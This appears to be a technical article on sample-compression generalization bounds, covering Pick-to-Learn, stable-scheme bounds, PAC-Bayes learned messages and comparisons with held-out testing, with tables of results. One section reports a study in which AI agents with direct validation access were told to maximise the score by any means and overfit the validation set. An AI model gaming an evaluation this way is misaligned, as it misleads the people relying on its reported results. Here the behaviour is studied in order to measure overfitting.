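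We can try this on the seven points from the first section, where 1.2, 2.5, 3.1 and 4.0 have the label 1, and 6.0, 7.3 and 9.8 have the label 0. Suppose the initial rule labels everything 0, and the algorithm always treats the largest mislabelled point as the worst example. The algorithm first adds 4.0. With only a positive example, the learner labels everything 1, so the algorithm adds 9.8. The learner then puts its threshold halfway between the two, at 6.9, which mislabels 6.0. After the algorithm adds 6.0, the threshold moves to 5.0 and every label is right. The algorithm has kept three examples, one more than necessary, because it never removes an example it has added.

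The reconstructor runs the same algorithm on the retained examples alone. The worst example in each round of the original run was retained, so both runs pick the same examples in the same order and end with the same network. The reconstructor needs no side information, but training must be deterministic, for example with a random seed fixed in advance. The scheme is also stable, because deleting an example that the algorithm never picked doesn't change any of its choices.

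### A tight bound for stable schemes

The 1986 theorem gives an error bound for this network, but stability allows a much tighter one. If the network would mislabel a new example, adding that example to the retained ones and running Pick-to-Learn again would change the retained set. The true error is therefore at most the probability that a new example changes the retained set.

Campi and Garatti bounded this probability in 2023. For k retained examples out of m, the current form of their bound is the ε that solves

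C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k) = (δ/m) · [C(k, k) + C(k+1, k)(1 − ε) + … + C(m−1, k)(1 − ε)^(m−1−k)].

When four of 10,000 examples are retained and the confidence is 99%, ε is 0.15%, compared with 0.18% from the argument with blocks and 0.38% from the 1986 theorem.

*Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) gives a short proof. In it, ε_k is the solution with k retained examples, and p(k, j) is the probability that both the first j examples compress to exactly the first k and a new example would change this retained set with probability above ε_k. All sets of k positions are equally likely to be retained, so for each j the sum of C(j, k) · p(k, j) over k is at most 1.

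Suppose that all m examples compress to the first k. By stability, the first j examples do too, and none of the other m − j changes the retained set. Therefore p(k, m) is at most (1 − ε_k)^(m−j) · p(k, j). We sum the first inequality over j from 0 to m − 1 and use the second to replace each p(k, j). By the equation for ε_k, the sum of C(m, k) · p(k, m) over k below m is at most δ. This sum is the probability that the bound fails. If the scheme keeps all m examples, the bound is 1 and cannot fail.

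Paccagnan and Tirlea also construct stable schemes whose failure probability is arbitrarily close to δ, so improving the bound requires assuming more than stability.

The bound also allows training errors, counting each misclassified example outside the retained set as if the scheme had kept it, so eight retained examples and three such errors give k = 11. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) prove that the true error is at most k/m plus a margin of order 1/√m, the same rate as for testing a fixed rule on m fresh examples.

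### What Pick-to-Learn certifies

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Paccagnan and colleagues made 60 separate datasets of 1,000 images each. In the best setting, they pretrained the initial network on 500 images and ran Pick-to-Learn on the other 500. The pretraining images do not count as retained images in the bound, because they are independent of the other 500. On average, the error bound was 14.3% at 96.5% confidence, and the error on the official test images was 7.2%. Solving the formula for the number of retained images at a bound of 14.3% gives about 47 out of 500.

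Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, trained small image networks from scratch to distinguish pairs of digits. The table gives their results in percent. The general bound applies to any subset scheme, while the stable bound was designed for Pick-to-Learn.

| Digits | Images retained | General bound | Stable bound, as published | Test error | Test error after ordinary training |
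|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 0.87 | 5.00 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.72 | 4.29 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.61 | 8.15 | 1.86 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 4 and 9 | 2.23 | 10.47 | 2.53 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.15 | 6.24 | 1.35 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The published stable bounds seem slightly too low. For the digits 0 and 8, the algorithm kept about 92 of 10,597 images, and solving the formula for these numbers at 99% confidence gives 1.25%, not the published 1.04%. Even a fixed rule that made 92 mistakes on 10,597 fresh images would have a bound of 1.10%. The corrected figure is still only a quarter of the general bound.

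None of these bounds depend on the number of parameters, so they also apply to larger models. Bazinet and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In the run with the best bound, the algorithm kept 0.79% of the reviews, and the model mislabelled 4.7% of the training data. The general bound was 13.9%, and the test error was 5.6%, compared with 4.2% after ordinary training. If the algorithm had stopped at a size fixed in advance, the training errors could have been counted in k along with the retained reviews, and the stable bound would have been about 5.5% (k/m) plus the margin.

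Training on so few examples can reduce accuracy much more in other problems. Decision forests that predict a power plant's output had a root-mean-square test error of 6.3 with Pick-to-Learn and 3.6 with ordinary training. The certified bound was 13.7.

The examples don't have to be labelled data. *Pick-to-Learn Calibration of an MPC Policy for an Origin-to-Destination Flight Problem* (2026) uses wind patterns to tune a flight controller. The algorithm tunes the controller on a few patterns, adds one under which the controller breaks a requirement, and tunes it again. It repeats this until the controller meets the requirement under all the remaining patterns.

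### Paying for a learned message

A compressor may send a message along with the retained examples. Under the 1986 theorem, a message of b bits adds b ln 2 to the bound's complexity term. A real-valued message can take infinitely many values, so we need another way to account for it.

PAC-Bayes bounds provide one. Before seeing the data, we fix a probability distribution P, called the prior, over the possible messages. After seeing the data, the compressor chooses another distribution Q, and the reconstructor draws its message from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error of the resulting rules exceeds their average training error by at most

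√[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) over messages drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q differs more from P. If P gives each of the 2^b binary messages the same probability and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is b ln 2, the usual term for a b-bit message. If Q puts all its probability on one exact real number, which has probability zero under a continuous prior, the divergence is infinite, so the digit code gets no guarantee here either.

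The compressor sends a vector μ, and the reconstructor adds random noise to it so that the divergence stays finite. If P is a standard Gaussian centred at zero and Q is the same Gaussian centred at μ, the divergence is |μ|²/2. A coordinate equal to 1 adds half a nat, or about 0.72 bits. Its later digits add nothing because the noise hides them.

*Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks as both compressor and reconstructor. The compressor selects a fixed number of examples and outputs a message. The reconstructor is a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Both are trained on a collection of related tasks before being applied to a new one. Because the reconstructor is already fixed by then, the bound for the new task includes a penalty only for the retained examples and the message,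 however many weights the hypernetwork produces.

In the main experiments, each task was to separate two classes from MNIST or from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The next table gives average bounds and test errors on new tasks, in percent.

| Summary | MNIST bound | MNIST test error | CIFAR-100 bound | CIFAR-100 test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained examples only (8 for MNIST, 4 for CIFAR-100) | 35.2 | 27.8 | 60.0 | 37.4 |
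| One example and a binary message (64 or 128 bits) | 28.0 | 15.5 | 74.5 | 30.5 |
| Real-valued message with 128 coordinates | 59.7 | 15.0 | 97.4 | 29.5 |
| Nothing | 53.3 | 49.7 | 54.4 | 50.6 |

On MNIST, the binary message improves both the bound and the test error. Specifying one example out of 2,000 and a 64-bit message takes 52 nats, only two more than specifying eight examples. On CIFAR-100, the message lowers the test error but weakens the bound. Each new task has at most 200 examples, and specifying four of them takes 18 nats, compared with 94 for one example and a 128-bit message.

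The real-valued message gives the lowest test errors, but its bounds are above 50%, too high to be useful for binary classification. The penalty for the message explains only part of this. Leblanc and colleagues keep each coordinate between −1 and 1, so the penalty for 128 coordinates is at most 64 nats, which is small for 2,000 MNIST examples. The bound applies to the average error when noise is added to the message, and that noise probably accounts for most of the gap between the bound and the test error.

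They also built a hybrid that could combine retained examples with a real-valued message. The version with the best validation error kept no examples, so its results were the same as for the message alone. Retaining examples helped, however, when the messages were very short.

A learned message lies between a subset summary and a synthetic dataset. It can combine information from the whole sample, as an invented point can, but a prior fixed in advance determines how much it adds to the error bound. The message could even be an invented image. A freely chosen CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits to encode. If each of its 3,072 pixel values lies one standard deviation from the centre of the prior, the PAC-Bayes complexity term is 1,536 nats, or about 2,200 bits. But the reconstructor would have to work with noise that has the same standard deviation as the prior.

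### Research strategies that fit into a few tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a similar argument to study AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent trains many models, checks each one on the same validation set, and uses the results to decide what to try next. The final model could therefore fit peculiarities of the validation set, but researchers have found surprisingly little overfitting of this kind. The paper tests whether this is because successful strategies have short descriptions.

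An "explorer" agent uses the validation scores to search for a good model. A second agent condenses the explorer's strategy into a short prompt. A fresh "reproducer" agent receives the prompt, the training data and some starter code, but not the validation set or the explorer's code. All three agents use Claude Opus.

Across eight datasets of tables, text and images, the explorers improved on their best score at 41 checkpoints. Reproducers given prompts of at most 32 tokens matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of them. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In one language-modelling task, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, and a 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce its result, but an eight-token prompt was not. When the prompt contained no strategy, reproducers did only as well as the explorer's first attempt.

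If the prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary V, there are at most |V|^(B+1) possible prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reproducer's validation error and true error then differ by at most

√[((B + 1) ln|V| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the size of the validation set. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 95% confidence, this is 20 percentage points with 5,000 validation examples and 6 points with 50,000. The bound is loose because it charges the same for a random string of tokens as for a familiar phrase. A prior based on a language model could charge less for likely prompts, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to construct one.

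Limiting the feedback gives tighter bounds. After each submission, the explorer learns only whether the model beat the best one so far. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are at most 14 million possible sequences of answers. For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper formula for classification gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five datasets of that type. The observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy on those datasets were at most 1.9 points. Explorers with this limited feedback did at least as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores.

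To check whether short prompts also reproduce overfitting, the researchers gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64. This is good evidence that a short prompt does not reproduce blatant overfitting, but the test was deliberately extreme and may not represent subtler kinds.

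The prompt bound covers the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. It also assumes that the language model did not memorise validation data during its own training, and the experiments cannot fully rule out such memorisation. The prompt limits only what the final model can have learned from the validation set. It does not summarise the training set, since the reproducer still trains on all of it.

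### Comparison with a held-out test set

For the 1,000-image MNIST datasets, Paccagnan and colleagues also trained networks on 700 images and tested them on the other 300. This held-out method gave an error bound of 12.9%, better than Pick-to-Learn's 14.3%, but its error on the official test images was 7.9%, compared with 7.2% for Pick-to-Learn. A PAC-Bayes method did worse on both, with a bound of 17.7% and an error of 8.8%. The held-out method took 5 seconds per dataset, while Pick-to-Learn took two minutes because it retrains the network after each new example.

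Pick-to-Learn had a clearer advantage in a regression problem with only 200 examples. It certified that at most 17.2% of predictions would miss by more than 0.1, compared with 25.0% for held-out testing. The actual rates were 6.4% and 17.3%. Part of this gap may come from training, because Pick-to-Learn selected examples by whether their predictions missed by more than 0.1, while ordinary training minimised a different loss.

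Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, compare the methods on larger datasets. They train a target network as usual, then use one of the methods to bound the error of a second network, the surrogate. When the target is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. The target's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, which they estimate from unlabelled examples that neither network trained on. The table gives the resulting bounds in percent, at a nominal confidence of 99%.

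| How the surrogate gets its bound | MNIST, ten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| Best other method of choosing a subset | 21.50 | 81.72 |
| Short description of the network's weights | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| *Test error of the target network* | 0.50 | 5.84 |

The random subset performs best on both datasets. Because its choice doesn't depend on the data, the remaining examples are an ordinary held-out test set, and the bound needs no penalty for selection, unlike the bounds for the other subset methods.

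When labelled examples are plentiful, a held-out test is therefore usually the better choice. For the digits 0 and 8, we could set aside 1,000 of the 10,597 images and train the network on the other 9,597. Three mistakes on the held-out images would give a bound of 1.0% with 99% confidence, below Pick-to-Learn's corrected 1.25%. Pick-to-Learn is worth the extra computation when examples are scarce or expensive and the network needs only a few of them. Paccagnan and colleagues give the example of spacesuit tests, where a single data point can be costly. A learned message is worthwhile only if there are many related tasks on which to train the reconstructor, and if each new task has enough examples to offset what the message adds to the bound.

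Limited feedback is useful when an agent has to consult the same test set repeatedly. With 5,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.9 points for a single model chosen beforehand. If the agent receives only a one-bit answer for each submission, the same basic formula gives a margin of 4.7 points for the seventh improvement among 50 submitted models, without any new test data.
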